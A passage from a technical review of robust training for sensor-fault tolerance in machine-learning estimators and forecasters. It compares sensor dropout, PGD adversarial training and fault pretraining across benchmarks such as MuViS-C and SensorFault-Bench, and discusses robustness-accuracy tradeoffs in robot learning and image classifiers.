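The group trained a transformer without any treatment and then with each of the three treatments, keeping the same architecture for each dataset. They also trained five other kinds of model without treatment. The first two columns of the table compare each model's errors with those of the untreated transformer, averaged over the nine datasets.

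| Model | Clean error | Error under fault | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | – | – | 1.72 |
| Transformer, sensor dropout | +27% | +10% | 1.48 |
| Transformer, PGD | +33% | −3% | 1.25 |
| Transformer, pretraining on faults | +20% | −11% | 1.27 |
| XGBoost | +9% | −19% | 1.28 |
| CatBoost | −2% | −21% | 1.39 |
| xLSTM-Mixer (recurrent) | −8% | −18% | 1.53 |
| PatchTSMixer | +42% | +16% | 1.40 |
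| ModernTCN (convolutional) | −23% | −5% | 2.11 |

Relative degradation makes the treatments look much more effective than they were. PGD reduced it by 27%, more than the other two treatments did, but almost all of that reduction came from a higher clean error, the denominator of the ratio. The error under fault fell by only 3%. This decrease depends on one dataset, tyre temperature, which has only 280 test windows. Without that dataset, the error under fault would be about 4% higher with PGD than with ordinary training.

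Sensor dropout also reduced relative degradation, but it raised the error under fault. Only pretraining clearly made estimates from faulty sensors more accurate. It lowered the error under fault on six datasets, while PGD lowered it on four (one of them by about 1%) and sensor dropout lowered it on one.

The untreated tree models, XGBoost and the similar CatBoost, had lower errors under fault than any version of the transformer, and XGBoost's relative degradation was about the same as that of the two best treatments. Brandt and colleagues attribute this to the structure of tree models but don't explain further. One likely reason is that a decision tree only compares each reading with fixed thresholds. Once a faulty reading is above the highest threshold, raising it further doesn't change the tree's output, whereas a neural network's output can keep changing.

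An engineer who starts with this transformer might therefore gain more from switching to CatBoost than from any of the treatments. But the best model varies with the task, and on heart rate ModernTCN performed far better than both tree models.

### How fair is the comparison?

Brandt and colleagues also invented the pretraining method, and they chose this transformer because their published code for the method uses it. However, they reported the method's failures in full and included XGBoost among the competitors when they could have picked easier ones. The settings they used for the other two treatments matter more than their stake in the method.

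They used an extreme form of sensor dropout, the version without a fixed probability, which blanks about half of the channels on average. With the racing data's 22 channels, only about one in 4 million training examples has every channel intact. The network therefore almost never trained on a complete window, which probably explains much of its error on clean data, as Mena and colleagues suspected for their pollution data. A lower dropout probability might have added less error.

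For PGD, 25% or 50% of each batch contained worst-case errors, with a limit of at most 0.3 standard deviations per reading. The largest faults in the benchmark are ten times that size. The group chose the limit and the other PGD settings for each dataset by minimising the clean error divided by a robustness score. The score was the geometric mean of clean error over faulty error, for $n$ test faults on one randomly chosen channel. If $e_0$ is the clean error and $e_i$ the error under fault $i$, they minimised

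$$\frac{e_0}{\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e_0}{e_i}\Big)^{1/n}} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} e_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

They intended this formula to reward both low clean error and robustness, but the clean error cancels out. The tuning therefore selected the settings with the lowest error under the test faults, regardless of their error on healthy data. The group had tuned the ordinary transformer for clean error alone, which widens the gap between the two models.

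All results come from a single training run per model and dataset. In a statistical test of the rankings by relative degradation, PGD ranked significantly better than the ordinary transformer, but no treatment ranked significantly better than the best untreated models. The comparison also tests fault augmentation only with blank channels. Engineers could train tree models on other simulated faults too, whereas PGD needs gradients, which decision trees don't provide.

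### Which treatment works against which fault?

The next table gives relative degradation for each fault, averaged over the datasets.

| Fault | Ordinary transformer | Sensor dropout | PGD | Pretraining | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck sensor | 2.53 | 1.73 | 1.51 | 1.46 | 1.63 |
| Bias | 2.28 | 1.75 | 1.43 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| Straight drift | 1.84 | 1.53 | 1.27 | 1.21 | 1.40 |
| Curved drift | 1.68 | 1.44 | 1.22 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
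| Excess noise | 1.84 | 1.89 | 1.35 | 1.53 | 1.26 |
| Outliers | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.18 | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| Scaling | 1.67 | 1.48 | 1.22 | 1.41 | 1.22 |
| Gradual scaling | 1.40 | 1.32 | 1.13 | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| Hard trimming | 1.19 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Soft trimming | 1.09 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.05 |

The pretrained model degraded least under stuck sensors, biases and both drifts. All four faults shift a channel for a long stretch, much as the constant offsets in pretraining do. The pretrained model also had the lowest absolute error of the nine models on these faults, so a high error on clean data doesn't explain its low degradation.

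PGD did best on both kinds of scaling, but only by a tiny margin over XGBoost, which did best on noise and outliers. Sensor dropout did best on trimming, which pulls readings towards the channel's average. At full severity, hard trimming produces the same blank channel that dropout simulates. However, neither PGD nor sensor dropout had the lowest absolute error on any fault, because untreated models started with lower errors on clean data.

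Under noise and outliers, the network trained with sensor dropout degraded slightly more than the ordinary transformer. Kurosawa found the opposite, but used a lower dropout probability and a different kind of data.

### Where each treatment failed

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. Each cell below gives the clean error followed by the mean error under fault, in the dataset's own units.

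| Dataset | Ordinary transformer | Sensor dropout | PGD | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser particles (PM10) | 97.3 / 106.2 | 95.7 / 108.6 | 94.7 / 101.4 | 108.1 / 118.4 |
| Fine particles (PM2.5) | 63.6 / 73.5 | 67.3 / 74.4 | 61.9 / 66.0 | 62.4 / 68.8 |
| Battery charge | 0.017 / 0.06 | 0.026 / 0.11 | 0.024 / 0.07 | 0.012 / 0.03 |
| Heart rate | 6.9 / 12.5 | 12.1 / 15.3 | 13.1 / 15.4 | 15.5 / 23.5 |
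| Tyre temperature | 3.8 / 8.2 | 4.7 / 5.7 | 3.5 / 4.6 | 4.3 / 5.0 |
| Racing, Monterey | 0.112 / 0.21 | 0.156 / 0.24 | 0.207 / 0.25 | 0.148 / 0.18 |

Pretraining more than halved the error under fault on the battery data and also lowered the clean error. On heart rate, it more than doubled the clean error, and its average error under fault was slightly worse than always predicting the average heart rate. The same happened on the chemical plant data. On both datasets, at least one fault made the network useless even at the lowest severity. The settings reused from the racing experiment may not have suited the heart-rate windows, which have 512 time steps instead of 20. The encoder may also have discarded details of the pulse that matter little for reconstruction, and the final stage of training couldn't recover them because the encoder was frozen.

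PGD nearly doubled the clean error on the heart rate and Monterey data, and also raised the error under fault. On PM10 and tyre temperature, it lowered the average error, but its crossing severity was 0.05, so the worst weakness remained. Sensor dropout raised the error under fault on the battery data by 64%, but it was the only one of the nine models whose crossing severity never fell below 0.2, although differences in crossing severity were not statistically significant.

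### When the system detects the fault

Brandt and colleagues also tested a simpler case, in which a detector identifies the faulty channel and the system replaces its readings with the channel's training average. Sensor dropout trains the network on exactly this kind of input.

This reversed the ranking. Relative degradation was 1.03 with sensor dropout, compared with 1.21 for pretraining, 1.28 for PGD, 1.36 for XGBoost and 1.72 for the ordinary transformer. Sensor dropout also had the lowest average absolute error, 24% below the ordinary transformer's in the same situation. Its worst degradation was 1.16, on the battery data.

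The protected network's error is still 27% higher than the ordinary network's when every sensor works. An engineer could avoid most of this increase by storing both networks and running the ordinary one until the detector finds a fault. Either way, the result assumes that the detector never misses a fault or flags the wrong channel.

### Why robustness can cost accuracy

The three-sensor estimator shows where the cost comes from. Its clean error is

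$$\sqrt{0.1^2 w_1^2 + 0.3^2 w_2^2 + 0.3^2 w_3^2}$$

Training with simulated offsets changed the weights from 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09 to 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27. The estimate then included more of the noise from the two worse sensors, and its error with healthy sensors rose from 0.09 to 0.12.

In return, the new weights reduce the typical error from 0.49 to 0.37 when an offset of 1 hits one of the three sensors at random. Whether the new weights are better overall depends on how often sensors fail. Judged only by average squared error, they are better only when a sensor is faulty more than about 6% of the time.

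The same calculation can be done roughly for the racing data in MuViS-C, using the plain average of the errors. Pretraining raised the clean error by 0.036 metres per second at Monterey and lowered the error under fault by 0.035, so it would reduce the average error only if some sensor were faulty more than about half of the time. For the other two sessions, the thresholds are about 40% and 54%. Few cars have sensors that bad, so robust training is justified only if large errors do disproportionate harm. For example, a very wrong sideslip estimate can make a car spin, while a slightly less accurate one only makes it a little less precise.

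Robust training lowers accuracy on healthy data in this example only because one sensor is more precise than the others. If all three were equally precise, equal weights would be the most accurate choice on healthy data and would also spread the risk evenly.

When the weights need not sum to one, robust training can also make the estimator less responsive. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) calculates this effect exactly for independent, normally distributed inputs of equal variance, with a limit on the sum of the squared input errors. The true weights that generated the data, $w_0$, minimise the clean error, but the penalty that adversarial training adds is smallest when every weight is zero. The best compromise is always $w_0/(1+\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ grows with the emphasis on the worst case. If $\gamma$ is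 0.25, the estimator's response to any real change is 80% of the correct size. The tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness remains even with unlimited data and computing power.

In *Robust Linear Regression*, Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023) extended the analysis to correlated inputs and other perturbation sets. For each radius, they derived a threshold for the extra clean error. An estimator allowed to exceed this threshold can get within a constant factor of the lowest possible worst-case error. Requiring a lower clean error may make the estimator less robust. The threshold depends on how the inputs vary together and how the output depends on them, so the extra clean error needed for robustness differs from one set of sensors to another.

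### Robots that became safer on paper and worse in practice

A higher average error doesn't show how a machine's behaviour will change. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues examined such changes in a small wheeled robot that follows a person. One network used camera images to recognise the hand gestures that switched the robot on and off. Another turned 541 laser distance readings into one of seven movement commands.

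The group distinguished three kinds of error:

- A **transient error** affects an isolated input, while the network handles all very similar inputs correctly.
- A **systematic error** affects every input.
- A **conditional error** affects a particular region of inputs, where the average error is high although it is low elsewhere.

They trained the gesture network on worst-case changes to each pixel, found with the fast gradient sign method. For the laser network, they used a generalisation they call safety-domain training. The engineer specifies whole sets of inputs, rather than a small neighbourhood around each training example, and the outputs allowed for each set. In the mildest version, the robot must not drive forward if three neighbouring laser readings are below 20 centimetres. Interval bound propagation then guarantees that the network's output is allowed for every input in the set.

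They tested each network in seven scenarios, such as driving around a table or through a narrow hallway:

| Laser network | Accuracy on held-out data | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

Only the network with standard training completed every scenario, but the group could construct laser readings that made it drive the robot forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. The guarantees ruled this out for the other networks. At levels 1 and 2, the robot failed only while driving forward near the boundary of the forbidden region, so the group classed these failures as conditional errors.

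The gesture network misread 2 gestures both after standard training and after training that allowed each pixel to change by one brightness step out of 255. When training allowed changes of two steps, which people can't see, it misread 18. These errors occurred across all seven scenarios, and the researchers classed them as transient. The researchers discussed systematic errors only in theory, as a possible result of training on small neighbourhoods across the whole range of inputs.

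Their theorem does not show that robust training caused the errors. Safety-domain training continues until the worst loss inside the specified sets is below a threshold $\delta$. The group assumes that the average training loss stays above $\delta$ and that the loss on new data outside the sets is at least as high as the training loss. It follows almost directly that expected loss is lower inside the sets than outside, and this would hold even if training had improved the network everywhere. The evidence that robust training caused the errors comes from the robot, where the group tested each network in only seven scenarios.

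### The follow-up and a newer result

A year later, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, checked whether newer methods changed the conclusion. They trained 456 models for three tasks, using larger networks, vision transformers (which process an image in patches) and improved training procedures.

In a driving simulator, most networks with standard training completed all 200 runs in familiar summer and winter conditions without leaving the road. When adversarial training allowed large pixel changes, none of the resulting networks drove safely. Adversarial training also led to more crashes in autumn and at night, conditions absent from the training data. No version of the laser network with a safety guarantee reached 80% accuracy, the level the earlier robot tests had suggested was necessary.

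The results on gestures were much better. The table compares two vision transformers on unaltered held-out images and on held-out images that an attack had altered by up to eight brightness steps per pixel.

| Network and training | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Small, standard | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large, standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large, improved adversarial training | 88.9% | 89.7% |

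Lechner and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. That conclusion doesn't fit this table, where adversarial training slightly raised the large network's accuracy, though within the variation between runs. Compared with the best standard network, adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points and raised accuracy under attack by almost 90. Their conclusion fits driving much better, because a small loss of accuracy there could lead to a crash.

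More recent work on robot arms found almost no loss of performance when sensors were healthy. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) started from a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. During training, an algorithm repeatedly selected the type of input disturbance that did the most harm, and PGD added an error of up to eight brightness steps to the images. The group also trained the model against worst-case errors in its movements. They then tested it in simulation with 17 disturbances, including camera faults, faulty movements and reworded instructions.

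| Training | Success, no disturbance | Average success, 17 disturbances | Success with dead pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.0% | 62.6% | 20.8% |
| Randomly chosen disturbances | 94.8% | 61.8% | 54.5% |
| RobustVLA | 95.5% | 76.6% | 93.8% |

The limit on pixel changes equaled the largest in Lechner and colleagues' driving test, in which no network drove safely. Several differences could explain the better result. Guo and colleagues used a far larger model with extensive pretraining and gave undisturbed examples equal weight in training, while the driving networks trained on attacked images. A robot arm can also correct a slightly wrong movement, whereas a car that leaves the road has failed. Guo and colleagues' method combines several techniques, so we can't tell from this result whether PGD alone would do so little harm when sensors are healthy.

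Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, tried to preserve performance on clean inputs by changing the order of training. They argue that a network must respond to fine detail in clean inputs but ignore some of that detail in disturbed ones, so training on both at once pushes its parameters in conflicting directions. They therefore trained three robot models first on increasingly severe disturbances and then on clean data alone. The models' success rates without disturbances changed by −1.0, −0.75 and +2.75 percentage points.

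The two-stage order helped mainly with garbled or misleading instructions. For image disturbances that had appeared in training, one model completed 51.3% of tasks after two-stage training, 51.1% after training on mixed data and 47.0% with no robustness training. The order of training may therefore matter less for sensor faults than the theory of conflicting directions suggests. In a small test on a real arm with no disturbance, success on one task fell from 8 to 6 out of 10, while the other task stayed at 10 out of 10.

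### When robust training also improves accuracy

In some experiments, robust training lowered the error on healthy data. Atif and colleagues' traffic-sign networks made fewer mistakes on clean images after training on images with camera faults. Windmann and colleagues found that training with PGD usually lowered the error on clean data when forecasting for a wind turbine, but not when forecasting Beijing's air quality.

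The amount of training data explains part of this pattern. A network trained in the ordinary way on little data fits accidental details of that data, and penalizing sensitivity limits how much those details affect the estimate. For linear regression, Javanmard and colleagues proved that adversarial training lowers the error on unperturbed inputs when there are fewer training examples than parameters, and raises it when there are many more examples than parameters.

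In MuViS-C, adversarial training with PGD lowered the transformer's clean error only on the three datasets with the smallest training sets (PM10, PM2.5 and tyre temperature), which have at most 11,918 windows each. These were also the only datasets on which it lowered the error under fault by more than about 1%. The improvements on the two pollution datasets are well within the statistical uncertainty, so the pattern is only suggestive. On the three racing sessions, which have 33,520 to 120,777 training windows, PGD raised the clean error by 68% to 85%. An engineer who sees PGD improve a prototype trained on a few thousand windows should therefore repeat the comparison after collecting more data, because PGD may then make the model worse.

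## Does the protection extend to faults that were not simulated?

Engineers can simulate only the faults that someone has thought of, but sensors can fail in other ways. How well a network works under a new fault depends largely on how that fault differs from the errors it trained on.

### Three ways for a fault to be new

A fault may be of a kind that was simulated but differ in severity. For example, a network trained on biases of up to one standard deviation may receive a bias of three standard deviations. In a linear estimator, tripling the bias triples the shift in the estimate, but a neural network's error may grow differently. If the network has learned to discount a reading that disagrees with the others, it may handle a large bias better than a small one. Engineers should therefore test faults both milder and stronger than the simulated ones.

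A fault can also be of a new kind, such as a delayed signal when training included only biases and noise, which makes it unseen in the strict sense. But the distinction between kind and severity isn't sharp. Doubling a slowly changing signal is almost the same as adding an offset, which is probably why pretraining on offsets helped against doubled signals in the racing data.

Familiar faults may also occur in a new combination. Suppose a network trained on single faults has learned to ignore whichever of three thermometers disagrees with the other two. If the true temperature is 20° and two thermometers both read 1° too high, the readings are 21°, 21° and 20°. The network then ignores the only healthy thermometer and outputs 21°.

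### Why a test with the training faults proves little

Suppose two thermometers measure the same temperature, and every simulated fault adds 2° to the first one's reading. A network can learn to use only the second thermometer when the first reads 2° higher. Its estimates are then nearly perfect on new data with the same fault.

Now suppose the second thermometer develops a bias of −2° when the true temperature is 20°. The readings are 20° and 18°, the same pattern as in training, so the network outputs 18°, an error of 2°. A plain average would have been off by 1°. Training on one fault has made the estimator worse at handling a closely related one, and a test with the training fault could not have revealed this problem.

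Atif and colleagues' traffic-sign test and the main comparison in the Lexus both have this limitation. To find out whether protection extends to other kinds of fault, researchers have to leave some kinds out of training and test on those.

### Separate faults for training and testing

Windmann and colleagues built this separation into SensorFault-Bench, which they released in May 2026. Its models forecast future values from the last 96 hours of readings, so the task differs somewhat from estimating a current quantity. The benchmark uses four datasets:

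| Dataset | Input channels | What the model forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing air quality | 12 | Fine-particle pollution, next 6 hours |
| Wind turbine | 65 | Power output, next 6 hours |
| Electricity transformer | 7 | All 7 channels, next 96 hours |
| San Francisco Bay Area traffic | 862 | All 862 channels, next 96 hours |

Eight faults count towards the score, and seven others are available only for training. The next table lists each scored fault at full severity beside the training faults with the most similar formulas.

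| Scored fault | Closest training-only faults |
|---|---|
| Constant offset of 0.75 standard deviations | Straight drift and curved drift, both reaching 1 |
| Signal shrunk to a quarter of its size | Signal doubled, either throughout or gradually; hard and soft trimming beyond 1 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 1 | None |
| A single spike of 7.5 | None |
| Half the window stretched fivefold in time | None |
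| Half the window compressed tenfold in time | None |
| Channels stuck at their last good reading | Packet loss: short bursts in which the last reading repeats |
| All channels missing for half the window, with the last reading repeated | Packet loss |

The training and test sets share no formula, but some of their faults are similar. For example, a stuck sensor and a burst of lost packets both produce flat stretches, which differ only in length and pattern. Noise, spikes and timing errors do not closely resemble any fault in the training set. The benchmark therefore tests both faults that resemble the simulated ones and faults that differ more from them.

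The program draws a new severity between 0 and 1 for each test window. The benchmark calculates degradation from mean squared errors, so a degradation of 1.44 means the typical error has grown by 20%. Each model's score is its highest degradation across the eight faults.

### How much the untreated forecasters degrade

The group first scored seven forecasters without any defence. Each cell gives the mean squared error on healthy data, followed by the degradation under the worst fault.

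| Forecaster | Beijing air | Wind turbine | Transformer | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of recent values | 0.353 / 1.35 | 0.389 / 1.32 | 0.634 / 1.29 | 1.270 / 1.21 |
| DLinear (linear) | 0.329 / 1.63 | 0.340 / 1.26 | 0.438 / 1.25 | 0.684 / 1.18 |
| GRU (recurrent) | 0.281 / 1.25 | 0.346 / 1.06 | 0.664 / 1.06 | 0.726 / 1.28 |
| ModernTCN (convolutional) | 0.301 / 1.50 | 0.336 / 1.18 | 0.462 / 1.22 | 0.575 / 1.27 |
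| TSMixer (simple layers) | 0.359 / 1.15 | 0.353 / 1.26 | 0.475 / 1.17 | 0.631 / 1.29 |
| PatchTST (transformer) | 0.338 / 1.38 | 0.354 / 1.20 | 0.431 / 1.31 | 0.453 / 1.68 |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 0.349 / 1.23 | 0.401 / 1.16 | 0.496 / 1.45 | 0.602 / 1.91 |

On the traffic data, PatchTST was the most accurate forecaster with healthy sensors, but ModernTCN had a lower error under its worst fault (0.728 compared with 0.759). Chronos-2, a large model which the group did not train on these datasets, degraded the most on the transformer and traffic data.

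Noise did the most damage to most forecasters on the Beijing and wind data, while missing data and stuck sensors were worst on the other two datasets. The number of quantities being forecast explains some of this difference. When Windmann and colleagues had the models forecast only the transformer's oil temperature over 96 hours, instead of all seven channels, the worst fault for every forecaster changed from missing or stuck readings to noise or a shrunken signal. Learned estimators also usually output a single quantity, so the Beijing and wind results are probably the better guide for them.

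These scores can also make faults look milder than they would be in another task. When the models forecast only the oil temperature and only six hours ahead, the worst fault multiplied the squared error by 5.6 to 7.5, partly because the error on healthy data was very small.

### What the defences changed

The group then applied seven methods to the five forecasters that they had trained themselves. Only fault augmentation used the seven training faults. Besides PGD, the other methods were:

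- randomised training, which adds random errors to the training inputs
- an ensemble, which combines the forecasts of several models
- randomised smoothing, which combines a model's forecasts for many noisy copies of the input
- adaptive robust loss, which changes how strongly large errors count during training
- RevIN, which normalises each channel by its own mean and standard deviation within the current window (PatchTST already does this, so the group tested RevIN on the other four)

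They ran the whole experiment three times with different random seeds. The table gives the change in worst-fault degradation in each run, averaged over the forecasters. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Beijing air | Wind turbine | Transformer | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | −0.136, −0.341, −0.170 | −0.059, −0.033, −0.103 | 0.000, +0.002, −0.001 | +0.023, +0.023, +0.009 |
| Fault augmentation | −0.039, −0.218, +0.009 | −0.019, +0.043, −0.052 | −0.001, −0.003, −0.003 | −0.025, −0.009, −0.043 |
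| Randomised training | −0.146, −0.366, −0.169 | −0.036, −0.031, −0.058 | −0.004, +0.002, −0.003 | +0.011, +0.012, −0.002 |
| Ensemble | +0.007, −0.422, +0.092 | −0.023, −0.022, −0.057 | −0.005, −0.002, −0.006 | −0.019, −0.018, −0.023 |
| Randomised smoothing | +0.001, −0.043, −0.009 | −0.002, +0.001, +0.006 | 0.000, +0.001, −0.001 | −0.021, −0.023, −0.017 |
| Adaptive robust loss | −0.024, +0.357, −0.027 | +0.144, +0.124, +0.024 | +0.001, 0.000, −0.008 | −0.007, −0.005, −0.011 |
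| RevIN | +0.053, +0.099, +0.043 | +0.110, +0.144, +0.041 | +0.124, +0.131, +0.121 | +0.267, +0.291, +0.274 |

The next table gives the average change in squared error over the three runs, first on healthy data and then under the worst fault.

| Method | Beijing air | Wind turbine | Transformer | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | +0.002 / −0.066 | −0.005 / −0.028 | −0.005 / −0.006 | −0.015 / −0.007 |
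| Fault augmentation | +0.004 / −0.022 | 0.000 / −0.003 | +0.002 / +0.001 | −0.007 / −0.018 |
| Randomised training | +0.024 / −0.045 | +0.001 / −0.013 | +0.008 / +0.008 | −0.004 / +0.002 |
| Ensemble | −0.010 / −0.049 | −0.004 / −0.016 | −0.004 / −0.007 | −0.017 / −0.033 |
| Randomised smoothing | +0.002 / −0.002 | +0.003 / +0.004 | 0.000 / 0.000 | +0.010 / +0.006 |
| Adaptive robust loss | +0.007 / +0.053 | +0.044 / +0.089 | +0.029 / +0.031 | +0.066 / +0.089 |
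| RevIN | +0.007 / +0.031 | −0.001 / +0.033 | −0.045 / +0.010 | −0.059 / +0.086 |

PGD reduced degradation in every run on the Beijing and wind data, where noise and other wrong values do the most harm. In the first run, it lowered the average degradation from 1.38 to 1.25 on the Beijing data and from 1.19 to 1.13 on the wind data, and it barely raised the error on healthy data. On the traffic data, PGD raised degradation in every run, but the forecasts mostly improved. The error fell on healthy data, and in two of the three runs it also fell under the worst fault. Degradation rose because the forecasts improved less with faulty sensors than with healthy ones.

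Randomised training helped about as much as PGD on the Beijing data, but it raised the error on healthy data by about 7%, mostly because of one architecture, TSMixer. The Beijing result is weak evidence that randomised training protects against unseen faults, because the method adds random errors to the inputs and the most harmful fault in that data was random noise.

The separate training faults were designed to test fault augmentation, which had the least consistent results of the three methods. It reduced average degradation on the traffic data in all three runs, but only because of PatchTST, whose degradation fell by 0.174, 0.087 and 0.244. Averaged over the other four forecasters, degradation rose slightly in every run. On the Beijing and wind data, the average effect changed sign between runs. PatchTST again had a large influence on the Beijing average. Without it, fault augmentation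 reduced degradation there by a small amount, 0.02 to 0.03, in every run.

Only the ensemble lowered the error on healthy data in every run on every dataset. RevIN increased degradation on every dataset. Windmann and colleagues suggest that a lasting fault distorts the mean and standard deviation that RevIN computes for the window, which spreads the error to the channel's whole history.

### Luck and the choice of settings

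Without any defence, PatchTST's degradation on the Beijing data was 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35 in the three runs, while its error on healthy data hardly changed. To find out why, the group examined 14 versions from the second run whose errors on healthy validation data were within 3% of the best. Spikes were the worst fault for four of these versions, which had an average degradation of 2.39, compared with 1.33 for the other ten. The four had a larger internal representation and a higher learning rate than most of the others, but their accuracy on healthy data did not reveal the weakness. An engineer who chooses between such models by their error on healthy data alone may therefore pick a fragile one.

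When the group selected each method's settings by error on validation data with the scored faults, fault augmentation's average improvement grew from 0.025 to 0.065 on the traffic data and from 0.039 to 0.090 on the Beijing data. PGD no longer increased degradation on the traffic data. This selection also changed what the test measured, because the scored faults had influenced the choice of model and so were no longer completely new, even though no network had trained on them.

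The measured benefit also depends on how severe the faults are assumed to be. The main test gives all severities equal weight. When the group made mild faults more common, PGD reduced degradation by 0.057 instead of 0.136 on the Beijing data, and by 0.018 instead of 0.059 on the wind data. If most real faults are mild, the benefit may be much smaller than in the main test.

Windmann and colleagues caution that low degradation is evidence of robustness only to the eight faults they tested. The scores can't be used to certify that a system is safe or to determine its operating limits, because the benchmark doesn't estimate how often each fault occurs, and the same normalised severity may correspond to very different physical errors in different sensors. They recommend testing a model on faults recorded from the system where it will run. They tested one kind of fault at a time, so their results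 provide no evidence about combinations, such as a biased sensor during a network outage.

### Similarity between training and test errors

Earlier research on images may explain this uneven protection. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained image classifiers on some kinds of altered images and tested them on others. In one experiment, classifiers trained on geometric changes, such as shifted copies of the image, handled motion blur much better than an ordinary classifier, even though none had trained on motion blur. Those trained on colour changes did not. The training method laid several altered copies of an image over each other, and an image laid over shifted copies of itself looks blurred.

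To measure such similarities, they used the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier, whose values they called features. An alteration $t$ changes the features by an average amount

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

where $\hat f(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$. The distance from a set of training alterations $A$ to a test corruption $c$ is then

$$d = \min_{a \in A} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}[f(c)] \big\|$$

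The average on the right side of the formula is over random versions of the corruption. The formula uses the closest training alteration instead of the average one because a network may need only a few relevant examples. In an experiment to check this, networks were trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. Their error on noisy images stayed low until the share of impulse noise in the mixture was almost zero.

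They then compared 512 training schemes, one for every combination of nine basic alterations. For 12 of 15 test corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 would mean that the closer scheme always had the lower error. Distance predicted error poorly for some corruptions, including changes in brightness.

If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on dissimilar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that differed most from those in ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark. They adjusted the difficulty so that an ordinary classifier made about as many mistakes on the new set as on ImageNet-C. The table gives the share of images each classifier got wrong.

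| Training | Standard corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions | Gain over ordinary training, standard | Gain, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AutoAugment (learned mix of alterations) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix (overlaid chains of alterations) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

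Patch Gaussian, the narrowest of these schemes, kept just over 10% of its benefit, while the broader ones kept between half and two thirds of theirs. Five other robust models, which relied mainly on more data or different architectures, showed no consistent increase in error on the new corruptions, so the new set doesn't seem to be harder in general.

The remaining gains of AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian came almost entirely from two of the ten new corruptions. Without those corruptions, the two methods' errors would have been 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. A benchmark with slightly different corruptions could therefore have produced a very different ranking.

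### From images to sensors

Mintun and colleagues studied only images, so applying their explanation to sensor faults is an inference. A simple calculation shows how it might apply. Suppose training includes drifts that rise in a straight line from zero, and the new fault is a constant offset. The best-fitting drift ends at 1.5 times the offset's value, and the typical difference between the two is half the size of the offset. Drifts match random noise much less closely, since the best-fitting straight drift accounts for only about 1% of the total squared size of 96 independent random errors. Training on drifts therefore exposes a network to errors fairly close to an offset, but not to any close to noise.

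The SensorFault-Bench results partly fit this account. Fault augmentation gave inconsistent results on the Beijing and wind data, where noise did the most harm and no training fault resembled it. It helped on the traffic data, where the worst fault for most forecasters was missing data, which resembles packet loss. PGD helped on the two datasets where noise did the most harm. It changes every reading by a small amount, so the errors it adds resemble noise more than a flat stretch.

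Other results don't fit as well. Missing and stuck readings were also the worst faults on the transformer data, yet fault augmentation had almost no effect there. On the traffic data, it greatly reduced degradation in only one of the five forecasters, PatchTST. PatchTST had the highest degradation to begin with, so perhaps the others had less to gain. Similarity between faults probably limits what the training can teach, but the architecture and the task also affect how much the network learns.

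Raw readings are also an imperfect way to judge how similar two faults are, because faults that look alike may affect a network differently. For example, a drift affects an estimate of a rate of change, but a constant offset doesn't. An engineer could adapt the image method by averaging how each fault changes the values in a network's hidden layer. This could identify likely gaps in the simulated faults, but the engineer would still need a formula for each fault or a recording of it.

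### Adversarial training and unforeseen attacks

Whether adversarial training protects against a fault depends on whether the fault lies inside the perturbation set. If the set allows errors of up to 0.3 standard deviations on every reading, a bias of 0.2 is inside it, but a bias of 3 is far outside. A neural network's output can change very little as errors grow to 0.3, then change rapidly as they grow further.

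Researchers who study deliberate attacks have the same problem, since an attacker can choose a method the defender didn't expect. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) cites 2019 work by Kaufmann and colleagues as evidence that a model's robustness can drop sharply when an attack breaks the assumptions behind its training. Dai and colleagues tested the eight core attacks from ImageNet-UA, a collection of image attacks that Kaufmann and colleagues had assembled. They also tested attacks that distort an image's geometry or change its colours, which a limit on small pixel changes doesn't describe well.

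They concluded that defenders can't anticipate every attack and should plan to update their models. In their method, continual robust training, a model first trains against the known attacks for 100 passes through the data, then for 10 more when someone discovers a new attack. Training only on the new attack can weaken the protection against the old ones, so they added a penalty on how far attacks move the network's outputs. In a sequence of three attacks, this penalty raised the share of images that the network classified correctly under all three by about 5.5 percentage points.

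The reasoning behind the penalty is easy to restate for an estimator. Let $\delta_1$ be a new input error and $\delta_2$ one from training. Then

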